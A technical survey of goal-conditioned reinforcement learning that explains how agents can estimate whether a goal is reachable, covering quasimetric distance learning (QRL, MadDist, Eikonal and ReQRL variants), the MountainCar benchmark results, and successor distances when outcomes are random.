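# Estimating whether a goal can be reached: temporal distances, quasimetrics and goal-conditioned values

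## What it means for a goal to be unreachable

Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a single agent learns to bring about many different outcomes, and a user picks one by supplying a goal. The agent may be a robot arm, a simulated figure in a maze or a piece of software, and the goal is often just a picture of the result the user wants. Many methods also learn to estimate how many steps the agent is from the goal, mainly so that the agent can choose actions that reduce that number. A very large estimate may also be a sign that the agent can never reach the goal.

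Suppose a user shows a robot arm a photograph of a red cup on a plate, but there is no red cup on the table. The goal is unreachable because no sequence of movements will make the table look like the photograph. Many arms would move anyway, since a typical planner compares candidate movements with one another and some candidate always comes out best. In *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026), however, an arm given a goal image of an absent object stayed still in all ten trials.

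A warning before the first action is useful partly because failed attempts waste money and time. *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes this case for software agents that call external tools, which can use long chains of reasoning and many tool calls on an infeasible task. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) describes a less obvious harm. Some agents propose intermediate goals for themselves, and a few of those goals are impossible. The agent then rates a plan highly because of the good things that would follow from reaching an impossible goal. A physical agent that keeps trying may also do something it cannot undo.

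### States, distances and values

A state is a complete description of the agent and its surroundings at one moment. An action is something the agent can do in that state, after which the environment moves to a next state. A policy is the rule the agent uses to pick actions, here based on both the current state and the goal. A goal is in theory a single state, but in practice it is usually a small region around one, so a cube within a few centimetres of its target counts as in place.

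The temporal distance from a state s to a goal g is the number of steps it takes to get from s to g. The optimal distance, d(s, g), is the fewest steps that any policy needs, and it is infinite if no sequence of actions leads from s to g. The on-policy distance is the number of steps that a particular policy takes, including detours. That policy might be the one used to record the training data. A goal-conditioned value is a learned score that is higher when the agent would reach the goal sooner or is more likely to reach it.

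Optimal distances obey the triangle inequality. For any waypoint w,

d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g).

The inequality holds because one way to get from s to g is to take the shortest route from s to w and then the shortest route from w to g. The shortest route from s to g cannot be longer than this one. If either leg is infinite, the right-hand side is too, and the inequality holds trivially.

Distances of this kind can differ by direction. A quasimetric is a function that allows this while still obeying the triangle inequality and giving zero from any point to itself. *On the Learning and Learnability of Quasimetrics* (Wang and Isola, 2022) gives travel under gravity and a grid with one-way doors as examples, and its definition allows infinite distances. *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning* (Wang, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) proves that the optimal costs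 of reaching goals form a quasimetric in every environment, and that every quasimetric gives the optimal costs of some environment. This motivates networks that can output only quasimetrics.

On-policy distances are not guaranteed to satisfy the triangle inequality. A policy may take one step from A to B when B is the goal and one step from B to C when C is the goal, yet take ten steps from A to C. The distance from A to C is then greater than the sum of the other two distances, which violates the inequality.

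### A four-state example

Take a world with four states, in which every move counts as one step. The agent can walk from A to B and back. From B it can drop off a ledge to C, and nothing leads up again. D is a closed room with no connection to the rest. These are the optimal distances:

| From \ To | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | 1 | 2 | ∞ |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | 1 | ∞ |
| **C** | ∞ | ∞ | 0 | ∞ |
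| **D** | ∞ | ∞ | ∞ | 0 |

Eight of the twelve distances between different states are infinite. Some goals become unreachable because of what the agent has already done. An agent at B can reach A in one step, but after the drop it can never reach A. The agent can get from A to B but not from A to D, so by the triangle inequality it cannot get from B to D either. Otherwise, it could get from A to D through B.

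No symmetric distance can fit this table, since it would have to give the same number to B→C (one step) and C→B (never). This matters in practice because many planners measure closeness to a goal by latent distance, the geometric distance between two embeddings. An embedding is the list of numbers into which a network compresses an image, and a view from the top of a ledge may have nearly the same embedding as a view from a metre below. *Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (2026) uses the example of an agent that may fall through thin ice to make the point that latent distance measures how close the agent is to the goal, but not whether it can still get there.

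### Why "very far" and "never" nearly merge

Most value-learning methods do not output a number of steps. In a common set-up, which *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026) adopts, the agent earns a reward of 1 when it first reaches the goal, and every step of delay multiplies that reward by a discount factor γ slightly below 1. If actions have certain outcomes, the optimal value of a goal d steps away is therefore

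V = γᵈ, and so d = log V / log γ.

*PathBridger* (Choi, Cho and Hong, 2026) uses the convention that γ to the power of infinity is 0, so a goal at infinite distance, meaning an unreachable one, has a value of 0. The triangle inequality for distances becomes a product inequality for values, V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g).

Another common convention charges the agent 1 for every step before arrival, again with discounting. The value is then −(1 − γᵈ)/(1 − γ), which approaches −1/(1 − γ) as the goal recedes. With γ = 0.99 the two conventions give:

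| Steps to the goal | Value with reward 1 at the goal | Value with penalty 1 per step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.990 | −1.00 |
| 10 | 0.904 | −9.56 |
| 100 | 0.366 | −63.4 |
| 500 | 0.0066 | −99.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.00004 | −99.996 |
| never | 0 | −100 |

If values were exact, they would separate reachable goals, which score above zero, from unreachable ones, which score zero. But a learned value has errors, which matter far more near zero. If the network is off by 0.005 in the first convention, the implied distance to a goal 100 steps away shifts by less than a step and a half. For a goal 500 steps away, the same error can give an implied distance anywhere from about 444 to 642 steps. An unreachable goal with an estimate of 0.005 instead of 0 looks like a reachable goal 527 steps away. Choi and colleagues mention a related problem for control: when the goal is distant, the differences in value between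 local decisions can be small compared with the network's errors.

*Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Opryshko, Quan and colleagues, 2025) used formulas like these to convert the values of several trained agents back into steps, clipping the results to exclude negative and infinite distances. Violations of the triangle inequality averaged at most 3.1 steps among states estimated to be close together, but between 575 and 588 steps over all triples of states. Short distances from these networks therefore seem usable, but long ones are barely consistent with each other, and an unreachable goal could only appear as a long distance.

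Predicting undiscounted steps avoids the compression, but the correct answer for an unreachable goal is then infinite. Wang and Isola observe that deep networks do not handle infinities well, and their theory assumes finite distances, which one can get by capping the largest. They also trained networks on the link distances between 685,230 web pages, using discounted distances as the training target. On pairs with a finite distance, their quasimetric networks were off by about two links. On pairs with no connecting chain of links, one network predicted about 70 and another about 125. Both predictions are suitably high, but because the value for unreachable pairs depends on the network, anyone who wants a cut-off has to find it again for each one.

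Random outcomes make low values even harder to interpret, because a low value can then mean that the goal is many steps away or that the agent is unlikely to reach it. A theorem in *SUN* (2026) shows that the value is exactly zero only for goals that no policy in the class considered has any chance of reaching. A goal that the agent reaches once in a thousand tries has a low but nonzero value.

### Four kinds of problem goal

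People use "impossible" loosely for several situations that call for different responses.

Some goals are unreachable because they don't match any possible state of the environment. For example, a goal image might show a cube halfway inside a table. An agent can't reach such a goal from any starting point, however long it has. Zhao and colleagues found targets like this among the outputs of generative networks that propose subgoals. Their examples come from a grid game and include an image of the board with no agent on it.

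Other goals are real states that the agent cannot reach from where it is. In the four-state world, A is such a goal for an agent at C. In the grid game, the agent collects a sword and a shield and can never drop either, so once it picks up the sword, it can no longer reach any state without the sword. A goal of this kind is harder to spot from the image alone, because the image is normal and the goal is unreachable only from certain starting states. The agent may even have been in the goal state a minute earlier.

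A third kind of unreachable goal needs more steps than the agent's budget, the number of steps it may take. With a budget of one step, an agent at A cannot get to C, which is two steps away. Zhao and colleagues define a target as feasible within τ steps if the agent's policy has a probability above zero of reaching it within that budget. Allowing more steps may be the sensible response to this kind, but it would not help with the first two.

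Finally, a goal may be merely unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution, meaning that it resembles nothing in the training data. The agent may well be able to reach it anyway. Opryshko and colleagues report that in the manipulation tasks they took from OGBench, a standard benchmark for goal-reaching agents, the evaluation goals lie outside the recorded data, yet agents are expected to reach them. A familiar goal can also be unreachable. An agent that has dropped from B to C knows A well but can never return to it. A detector of unfamiliar goals would therefore flag the reachable OGBench goals and miss A.

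### Training data made of successes

These distinctions are hard to learn from the usual training data. A goal-reaching agent fails most of the time at first, and a recording of a failure contains no reward to learn from. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) addressed this in *Hindsight Experience Replay* with a method now known as hindsight relabelling. They explain it with the example of a hockey player whose shot misses the net to the right, but would have scored if the net had been further to the right.

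The agent tries for a goal g and passes through states s₀, s₁, up to s_T without reaching g. The training algorithm then replays this recording with a goal that the agent did reach, in the simplest version the final state s_T, and recomputes the rewards, so the failed attempt at g becomes a successful attempt at s_T. This is valid because the goal affects which actions the agent picks but not how the environment responds to them. According to *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026), this is still the most common form of goal relabelling.

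Relabelling works well, even on goals the agent has never seen. Andrychowicz and colleagues tested it on a row of n bits, where each action flips one bit and the goal is a target pattern. Relabelling raised the longest row their algorithm could solve from 13 bits to 50. There are more than a quadrillion patterns of 50 bits, so the agent had seen almost none of them, but every one was reachable within 50 flips.

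Relabelling cannot supply an example of an impossible goal, because each relabelled goal is a state that the agent reached from an earlier state in the same recording. Suppose the recordings in the four-state world consist of the single trip A, B, C. Relabelling yields the pairs A→B in one step, B→C in one step and A→C in two. It yields neither B→A, which is possible, nor C→B, which is not, so the data can't distinguish the possible trip from the impossible one. A recorded trip of d steps proves that the optimal distance is at most d, but it gives no lower bound. Recorded trips therefore cannot show that a goal is unreachable, since that would mean showing that its distance is infinite.

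Negative examples have two obvious sources. One is the original goal, which Andrychowicz and colleagues also kept in the replay data. *Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) uses the mismatch between that goal and the actual outcome as negative feedback. But a miss shows only that one policy failed to reach the goal on one attempt. The other source is random pairs of states and goals from unrelated recordings. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, treat these pairs as unlabelled because nobody knows which are reachable, and note that counting them all as negatives would wrongly penalise the reachable ones. Their classifier corrects for this by assuming what share of the random pairs is reachable.

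The gap matters when an agent is given goals from another source. Zhao and colleagues point out that an evaluator trained only with later states in a recording as goals has not been trained on earlier states as goals, and has not been trained at all on the invented states that a generator may propose. For such goals, its output is whatever the network happens to extrapolate.

### How a world-model planner treats a goal

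Many recent agents plan with a world model instead of learning a value. A world model is a network that predicts the next embedding from the current embedding and an action. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) describes the planning loop. An encoder turns the current image and the goal image into embeddings. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences, and the world model predicts, step by step, where each would lead. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between its final predicted embedding and the goal embedding, draws a new batch similar to the best sequences, and repeats this several times. The agent then executes the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image and starts again.

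This loop has no way to signal that a goal is impossible. The encoder produces an embedding for any image, including one of an absent cup, and some imagined state is always the nearest to it. An agent coming to a halt is also poor evidence that its goal is unreachable. *Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case with perfect predictions and perfect short-range search in which the planner stands still forever although the goal is reachable. The agent can move only along a curved track that first leads away from the goal in straight-line distance. Because the planner looks only a few steps ahead, it rates every movement as worse than staying still. Stalling also occurred in simulation on PushT, a task of pushing a block into position, where a planner of this type failed on 125 of 128 goals and stalled in 100 of those failures. All the goals were reachable, since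 they were images from later in the same recordings as the starting images.

### The two errors of a reachability test

A reachability test takes a state and a goal and passes or rejects the goal, usually by comparing a learned distance or value with a threshold. If the test passes an unreachable goal, an error called a missed impossibility, the agent commits to something that will never happen. A false alarm, where the test rejects a reachable goal, makes the agent give up on something it could have done. Zhao and colleagues add that an agent that wrongly rejects a good target may turn to a riskier one.

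Lowering the threshold reduces false rejections of reachable goals but accepts more unreachable ones. With a discount of 0.99, a rule that rejects every value under 0.01 wrongly rejects a goal 500 steps away, whose true value is 0.0066. A threshold of 0.001 accepts that goal, but also accepts any unreachable goal whose value the network estimates at 0.002 instead of 0. Whether a rejection is an error also depends on the agent's step budget. If the agent has only 100 steps, rejecting the 500-step goal is correct, so an error rate is hard to interpret without knowing the budget it assumes.

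False alarms are also easier to measure than missed impossibilities, because they show up on ordinary benchmark goals, nearly all of which are reachable. A test that judged every goal reachable would raise no false alarms on those benchmarks, and only goals known to be unreachable could show that it misses every impossible one. Such goals are hard to find outside small artificial worlds, because repeated failure doesn't prove that a goal is unreachable. Zhao and colleagues therefore built a grid game small enough for a computer to work out exactly which states can be reached from which others.

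## Quasimetric reinforcement learning on MountainCar

The number of steps in a recorded trip is an upper limit on the distance from its start to its end, but the recording gives no lower limit. Quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2023, sets a lower limit by assuming that any two states are as far apart as the recordings allow. It produces an estimate d(s, g) of the optimal distance from state s to goal g.

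### Pulling states apart

Wang and colleagues explain the idea behind QRL with two objects joined by several chains. If someone pulls the objects apart, they stop when the shortest chain is taut, so the distance between them is the length of that chain. In QRL, the objects are states, the links are recorded transitions, and training pulls the states apart.

Training first holds the links to their length. If a recording contains a one-step move from s to s′, then d(s, s′) may not exceed 1. Training also draws a random state and a random goal, usually from unrelated recordings, and increases the distance between them. The triangle inequality turns the limits on single moves into limits on whole routes. If one recording contains a move from s to w and another contains a move from w to g, then d(s, g) cannot exceed 2, even though no recording contains the whole trip. The push on d(s, g) therefore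 ends at the length of the shortest route that recorded moves can form. Written out, QRL looks for the d that

maximises the average of d(s, g) over random states s and goals g,

subject to: the average of max(d(s, s′) − c, 0)² over recorded transitions is at most ε²,

where c is the cost of the transition, here always one step.

In theory, the limit on overestimation applies to every transition, but the implementation limits only the average. Wang and colleagues set ε to 0.25, so the mean squared overestimate can be as high as 0.0625. The network could overestimate only one transition in 10,000, but by 25 steps, and still be within the limit, since 25² / 10,000 = 0.0625. The learned distance between two states may therefore be too large when the move connecting them is rare in the recordings, such as passing through a door that was open only once.

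### A network that obeys the triangle inequality

The objective has no term for the triangle inequality, so the network has to guarantee it. An ordinary network that takes two states and outputs a number doesn't guarantee it. In their 2022 paper on learnability, Wang and Isola trained such networks on a space of three points, giving them eight of the nine distances. The triangle inequality required the ninth to be between 28 and 31. The networks fitted the eight distances closely, but their predictions for the ninth badly violated the inequality.

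Wang and Isola also proved that a class of learning algorithms can fail in this way. Suppose the training data give a distance of 100 from x to z and 1 from w to z. If the data also give a distance of 1 from x to y, then y must be at least 99 from z, because otherwise the detour through y would be shorter than 100. If the data instead give a distance of 1 from y to w, then y is at most 2 from z. An ordinary network receives each pair as one list of numbers, with nothing to link y as a destination to y as a starting point. With stand-in points filling the remaining places, the two data sets are equivalent for such an algorithm, so it must predict the same distance from y to z in both cases, and at least one of the predictions will be badly wrong.

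The class includes nearest-neighbour prediction and, under an idealised model of training, very wide ordinary networks. On specially constructed large spaces, these algorithms fail by an arbitrarily large factor with a probability of about one half or more, unless the training set contains almost all pairs or very few. This is a worst-case result, and an ordinary network may do better on a given task. Still, a goal two steps away and a goal 99 steps away can receive the same estimate even when the data are enough to determine which is closer.

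QRL uses a network that cannot make this error, the interval quasimetric embedding of Wang and Isola (2022), in *Improved Representation of Asymmetrical Distances with Interval Quasimetric Embeddings*. An encoder turns each state into a table of numbers with k rows and l columns. If u and v are the tables for two states, row i contributes

dᵢ(u, v) = total length covered by the intervals [uᵢⱼ, max(uᵢⱼ, vᵢⱼ)], for j = 1 to l.

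A column adds an interval only where v is larger than u, and overlapping stretches count once. Take a row with the values (0, 1, 5) in u and (2, 3, 4) in v. From u to v, the first two columns give the intervals from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 3, which together cover a length of 3, and the third column gives nothing. From v to u, only the third column contributes, with a length of 1. The overall distance is either the sum of the rows or, in QRL, a learned mixture of the largest row and the average row:

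d(u, v) = α · maxᵢ dᵢ(u, v) + (1 − α) · meanᵢ dᵢ(u, v), with α between 0 and 1.

The triangle inequality holds whatever numbers the encoder produces. In any column, a point inside the interval from u to a third table w is also inside the interval from u to v if it lies below the value of v, and inside the interval from v to w otherwise. The intervals for the trip through v therefore cover every point that the intervals for the direct trip cover.

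Since the tables contain finite numbers, the formula always gives a finite distance. Wang and Isola tested it on the same graph of web pages as their earlier embeddings. On connected pairs it was off by about 1.3 links. For unconnected pairs, the sum version predicted about 118 links and the mixture about 90. Training again did little to push these predictions towards infinity because distances were discounted. At 0.9 per link, 90 links becomes about 0.00008, and an unreachable page is exactly 0. In the sum version, tables with more rows often led to larger predictions for unreachable pairs. One older embedding output infinity in this test, but only because of numerical overflow.

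### The recovery theorems and infinite distances

Wang and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, the best d under QRL's objective equals the optimal distance for almost every pair of state and goal that can be sampled. The environment must be deterministic, the limit must hold for every possible transition, and the search must range over all quasimetrics. The proof is that no d that respects the limits can exceed the length of the shortest path, and the optimal distance respects the limits and equals that length for every pair, so it maximizes the objective.

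The first half of this proof matters for impossible goals because it shows that d never overestimates the distance if it respects the limit on every possible transition. A goal estimated to be 900 steps away would then be at least that far, and an agent with a budget of 200 steps could safely reject it. But training on a data set enforces the limit only on the transitions it contains, so d may still overestimate.

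A second theorem covers networks that can approximate any quasimetric, and allows the learned distance d across each transition to exceed the transition's cost by a small ε. For most pairs of states, d is at most (1 + ε) times the optimal distance, and falls below that value by no more than √ε. The share of pairs that are exceptions is at most √ε times the average optimal distance. For example, if ε is one in a million and the average distance is 50 steps, at most 5% of pairs are exceptions. The theorem also assumes a compact state space and a continuous optimal value, which together keep all distances bounded.

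Neither theorem covers unreachable goals, because Wang and colleagues allow a quasimetric to take only finite values, whereas both of the 2022 papers by Wang and Isola also allow infinity. Under the narrower definition, the optimal distances of the four-state world are not a quasimetric, because eight of them are infinite. Strictly, then, the equivalence between optimal costs and quasimetrics holds only in environments where the agent can get from every state to every other. The exact-recovery proof compares the average of d with the average optimal distance, which proves nothing when the average optimal distance is infinite. In the second theorem, the permitted share of exceptions becomes infinite too. The 2022 papers do not cover unreachable goals either, because their approximation theorems assume finite distances even though their definitions allow infinite ones.

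The cap on distances that Wang and Isola suggest, which QRL lacks, would fix much of this. The triangle inequality would still hold, and every unreachable goal would have a distance equal to the cap, so a threshold could detect these goals, along with any very distant ones.

### The four-state world under QRL

Suppose the recordings cover every move in the four-state world: A to B, B to A, and the drop from B to C. They also include an agent waiting in the closed room D. QRL caps the distance for each of the three moves at 1, and the triangle inequality caps the distance from A to C at 2. Training pushes these four distances up to their caps, which are the correct values.

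Nothing limits the distance from C back to A. No recorded move leaves C, so no chain of moves ends the push, and the same goes for every trip into or out of D. The plain objective has no maximum here, because a larger distance from C to A always improves it. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that plain maximisation tended to inflate the network's weights and slow down training, so they maximise a softened function of the distance instead:

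φ(x) = −100 · log(1 + e^(5 − x/100)).

The slope of φ is the strength of the push. It is 0.99 at a distance of 0, 0.5 at 500 steps, 0.007 at 1,000 and 0.00005 at 1,500. The distance from C to A therefore grows quickly at first, then ever more slowly, and ends up large but finite. Because φ never becomes flat, its final value depends on when training stops and on settings such as the learning rate. It also depends on the version of φ. For robot tasks with 50-step episodes, Wang and colleagues used one whose slope has already halved at 15 steps, so a threshold chosen for one version would not carry over to the other.

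The triangle inequality still limits how much some of these large distances can differ. A and B are one step apart in both directions, so the distances from C to A and from C to B can differ by at most 1. If QRL estimates one of them at about 900, its estimate of the other must also be about 900.

If the recordings never show D, however, training never pushes D away from anything, because QRL draws its random goals from recorded states. The estimate for D is then whatever the network extrapolates. A large estimate is therefore a sign of unreachability only for goals that resemble the data, and not for a photograph of a cup that appears in no recording.

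If the recordings contain only the single trip from A to B to C, QRL pushes up the distance from B to A exactly as it pushes up the distance from C to B. A trip that is merely missing from the recordings therefore gets the same large distance as one blocked by a ledge.

### The MountainCar test

In MountainCar, a control problem, a weak car in a valley has to reach the top of a hill. Gravity and momentum make travel between states strongly asymmetric. Wang and colleagues rounded the car's position and velocity to 160 values each, which gives 25,600 states, few enough to compute the true distances. The data were 199,888 transitions from 1,019 episodes of a random policy. Each state has three actions, so there are 2.6 transitions per state-action pair on average, and a random policy does not spread them evenly.

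Each trained agent was tested from all 25,600 starting states. It had 200 steps to reach the goal and lost a point for every step before it arrived. One task was to reach the hilltop. The other used nine goal states, and the agent reached a goal by entering the block of 13 by 13 states around it. The scores below are normalised so that a perfect planner gets 100, and the learning methods' scores are averages over five training runs.

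| Method | Hilltop | Nine goal states |
|---|---|---|
| QRL, trained for many goals | 95.89 | 85.55 |
| QRL objective with a symmetric distance | 96.13 | 73.27 |
| Q-learning with relabelling | 89.27 | 22.06 |
| Q-learning with relabelling and a quasimetric network | 96.33 | 85.53 |
| Contrastive RL | 83.91 | 53.75 |
| Contrastive RL with a quasimetric network | 83.90 | 72.28 |
| Exact planner, recorded transitions only | 69.22 | 75.89 |
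| Exact planner, full dynamics | 100 | 100 |

Q-learning is the standard method of updating each value from the value of the next state. Contrastive RL estimates on-policy distances by distinguishing states from the same recording from random states. The symmetric version of QRL matches the original on the hilltop goal but scores 12 points lower on the nine goals, where the direction of travel matters in more varied ways. Contrastive RL's result varies too much between runs for fine comparisons, with a standard deviation of 33 points.

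Much of the gain seems to come from the network rather than the objective. Giving Q-learning a quasimetric network raises its score on the nine goals from 22.06 to 85.53, about the same as QRL's. Wang and colleagues argue for the objective from other evidence. In their plots of the learned values, QRL captures the structure of the true distances sooner and in finer detail, and on simulated robot arms, Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the weakest methods.

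### When a missing route looks like no route

Both exact planners find shortest paths without error, and they differ only in which transitions they may use. The first may use every transition the physics allows, and the second only those in the data set. This restriction lowers the second planner's score by 24 points on the nine goals and by 31 on the hilltop. Some of the loss may come from goals with only a slower recorded route, and some from goals with no recorded route at all, but the scores don't show how much comes from each. For a goal with no recorded route, the second planner would compute an infinite distance, the same as for a goal the car can never reach.

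QRL used the same recordings as this planner but beat it by 10 points on the nine goals and by 27 on the hilltop, probably because its network generalised. Similar states get similar embeddings, so limiting the distance for one recorded move also keeps the distance low for similar unrecorded moves. This is usually right in MountainCar, because neighbouring states obey nearly the same physics. But the method can't distinguish a move that is missing from the data from one that is impossible. It may therefore judge a reachable goal unreachable if the network fails to fill in a missing move, or judge an unreachable goal reachable if the network fills in a move across a real barrier.

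The scores measure control, so they do not show how often either error occurs. An agent that picks the action with the smallest remaining distance only needs to rank its few options correctly, so it can score well whether its network puts an unreachable state at 600 steps or at 6,000. Wang and colleagues did not score QRL on telling reachable goals from unreachable ones. They do suggest that if d is small but no short route appears in the data, the agent should test the estimate during exploration. The agent could test a large d the same way, since it takes more data to tell an unrecorded route from one that does not exist.

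### Minimum action distance

In *Learning the Minimum Action Distance*, Steccanella, Evans and colleagues (2025) define the minimum action distance from s to g as the smallest number of steps after which some policy has a nonzero probability of being in g, or infinity if no policy ever does. They characterise it by the same programme as QRL, as the largest distance that is at most 1 for every possible one-step move and satisfies the triangle inequality. They prove that no function meeting these conditions exceeds the minimum action distance for any pair of states. This bound applies to each pair separately and is infinite for unreachable pairs, so those pairs do not invalidate the result for the others.

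The minimum action distance ignores how likely a move is, which matters when outcomes are random. If a jump reaches the goal once in a thousand tries and otherwise drops the agent into a pit for good, the minimum action distance is one step. The expected number of steps is infinite because, as Wang and Isola note, it is finite only if some policy reaches the goal with certainty. QRL assumes deterministic outcomes, but its ideal version would give the optimistic answer of one step here, because a single successful jump in the data limits the distance to 1.

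MadDist, one of the two training methods that Steccanella and colleagues propose, nearly caps the distances it learns. It pushes random pairs of states apart only until their distance reaches a chosen value, d_max, so the designer knows where the push on an unreachable pair stops. It also uses more of each trajectory than QRL does, because it trains on the number of steps between states that are far apart in the trajectory as well as on single moves.

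In tests with known distances, MadDist's estimates tracked the true distances more closely than QRL's in every environment. Steccanella and colleagues then tested whether this helps an agent by giving a simple planner the true simulator and each learned distance as its measure of progress. In a giant maze where the data consisted of short trips, the planner succeeded in 99% of attempts with MadDist and 95% with QRL. On a four-legged robot with data from undirected exploration, the figures were 80% and 49%.

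One of their test worlds, a grid with a locked door, contains impossible goals. Once the agent has picked up the key, it can never drop it, so it can't return to any state in which it doesn't hold the key. The sword in the grid game of Zhao and colleagues works the same way. But the accuracy scores are correlations and ratios between predicted and true distances, which are meaningless when the true distance is infinite, so they cannot show whether d_max indicates that a goal is impossible.

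### Limits on slope instead of on moves

QRL needs recorded moves, and Giammarino and Qureshi (2025), in *Goal Reaching with Eikonal-Constrained Hierarchical Quasimetric Reinforcement Learning*, remove that requirement. They let the time step shrink towards zero and assume that the agent can move at unit speed in any direction. The limit on each recorded move then becomes a condition on the slope of the distance,

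‖∇ₛ d(s, g)‖ = 1,

which is a form of the Eikonal equation. Moving directly away from the goal by a small amount raises d by the same amount. To check the condition, training needs only a sampled state and a sampled goal. Giammarino and Qureshi suggest drawing both from the free space of a map, for example.

This gives better coverage but discards the evidence about what the agent can do. A recording of the four-state world contains the drop from B to C and no climb back, whereas the slope condition treats climbing as being as fast as falling. If the samples include states all the way down the ledge, the condition limits the estimated distance from C to B to the height of the ledge, even though the trip is impossible. Similarly, if a map includes a sealed room, samples from inside the room do not show that it has no door. The theory does not cover such cases because it assumes a finite optimal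 distance throughout the free space. Giammarino and Qureshi acknowledge that equal speed in all directions will not suit every environment, and they add a hierarchy of subgoals to reduce the effect of this assumption.

### An error bound that grows with the distance

The most recent variant, ReQRL, restores information about the agent's abilities. In *Learning Goal-Reaching Quasimetric Geometry from Finite-Time Reachability*, Yamada, Pence and Singh (2026) point out that a vehicle that cannot move directly sideways can still shift to one side by combining turns with forward and backward motion. They fit a simple linear model of the dynamics to the data and use it to estimate which displacements the agent can produce in k steps, where k ranges from 1 for a point in a maze to 48 for a simulated humanoid. They then apply the slope condition to those displacements. "Reachability" here refers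 to these short movements, not to whether the agent can reach the final goal.

This helps a lot on OGBench mazes. With exploratory data from a four-legged robot in a large maze, Yamada and colleagues report success rates of 0% for QRL, 9% for the Eikonal method and 83% for ReQRL. So a failure by QRL or the Eikonal method was not evidence that the goal was unreachable.

ReQRL also comes with a bound on its error. Under the theorem's conditions,

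|d(s, g) − d*(s, g)| ≤ η · d*(s, g) + β,

where d* is the optimal distance, β limits the error close to the goal, and η, which must be below 1, combines the violation of the slope condition with the error from treating the distance as locally linear. If η is 0.1 and β is 1, the estimate for a goal 20 steps away is off by at most 3 steps, and for a goal 500 steps away by at most 51. For an unreachable goal the right-hand side is infinite, so any finite estimate would satisfy the inequality. The theorem in fact excludes this case by assuming that d* is finite. It also assumes the true set of reachable displacements, whereas ReQRL works with an estimate.

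Missing data also affects that estimate. To find the walls of a maze, ReQRL marks the grid cells that the recorded agent visited, fills small gaps and treats the edge of the marked region as a boundary. A corridor that the agent never entered therefore falls outside the boundary, as a wall does. Yamada and colleagues list this dependence on data coverage as a limitation and note that QRL and the Eikonal method share it.

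## Contrastive temporal distances when outcomes are random

QRL measures the distance to a goal as the fewest steps needed to reach it, which works as long as every action has a certain outcome. *Transitive RL* (2025) makes the same assumption. When outcomes are random, the number of steps varies between attempts. Taking the average doesn't solve this because, as with the one-in-a-thousand jump, any risk of never reaching the goal makes the average infinite. If a robot drops a ball into a cup within 10 steps on 99% of attempts, but the ball rolls out of reach on the rest, the average is infinite. It would also be infinite if there were no cup.

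Even when the average number of steps to a goal is finite, it can be hard to estimate accurately. *Hitting Time Isomorphism for Multi-Stage Planning with Foundation Policies* (2026), which predicts expected steps without discounting, warns that small one-step errors can become large errors in value when reachability is poor. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of success at each step needs 100 steps on average. If its model estimates the chance as 0.5%, the prediction doubles to 200.

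An older measure, the "dynamical distance", ignores failed attempts. *Automatic Goal Generation using Dynamical Distance Learning* (2021) describes it as the average number of steps between two states over episodes in which the agent visited both. By this measure the cup is 10 steps away, and it would still be if the robot succeeded on only one attempt in a hundred. The measure can also violate the triangle inequality. Suppose 1% of attempts go from s through w to g in two steps, and the other 99% reach g in 100 steps by a route that avoids w. The distances from s to w and from w to g are then one step each, but the distance from s to g is about 99 steps.

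### The successor distance

Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, replace the count of steps with a probability. Imagine a clock that stops at each step with probability 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. The discounted visit probability p(g | s) is the chance that an agent starting at s is in g when the clock stops:

p(g | s) = (1 − γ) · Σₖ γᵏ · P(the agent is in g after k steps).

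The successor distance compares this with the same probability for an agent that starts at the goal:

d(s, g) = min over policies of log [ p(g | g) / p(g | s) ].

Without the numerator, a state could have a nonzero distance to itself, because an agent that starts at g may have moved on when the clock stops. The ratio also simplifies. All visits to g happen at or after the first arrival, and from then on they follow the same pattern as if the agent had started there. If H is the step of the first arrival, p(g | s) is therefore p(g | g) times the average of γ^H, so

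d(s, g) = min over policies of −log E[γ^H].

An attempt that never reaches the goal now contributes 0 to the average instead of infinity, so a small risk of failure raises the distance only slightly. The distance is infinite only if no policy has any chance of reaching the goal, because the average is then 0 for every policy. Infinity is the right value for recognising an unreachable goal, although Myers and colleagues list infinite distances among the limitations of their definition.

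The triangle inequality still holds when outcomes are random. Suppose the agent heads for a waypoint w and, once there, switches to the best policy for g. The times of the two legs add, so their discount factors multiply, and the average of γ^H for the whole trip is at least the product of the averages for the legs. The best policy for g does at least as well as this detour. Taking −log turns the product into a sum, which gives d(s, g) ≤ d(s, w) + d(w, g). The same argument works for a single policy that ignores the goal. The policy in the first section could violate the inequality only because it behaved differently for each goal.

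### Time and probability in one number

If the agent is certain to arrive in n steps, the successor distance is n · log(1/γ), or about 0.01005 per step when γ is 0.99. If it arrives with probability P after n steps and otherwise never, the distance is n · log(1/γ) − log P. These are some examples with γ = 0.99:

| Chance of arriving | Steps if the agent arrives | Successor distance | Certain trip with the same distance |
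|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 1.005 | 100 steps |
| 40% | 10 | 1.017 | 101 steps |
| 100% | 690 | 6.935 | 690 steps |
| 0.1% | 1 | 6.918 | 688 steps |
| 0% | never | ∞ | none |

The first two goals differ in distance by about one step, although the agent always reaches one and misses the other on most attempts. A threshold on the successor distance that accepts the goal the agent always reaches in 690 steps also accepts the goal it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of reaching. A user who wants at least a 90% chance of success therefore can't get it by choosing a distance threshold.

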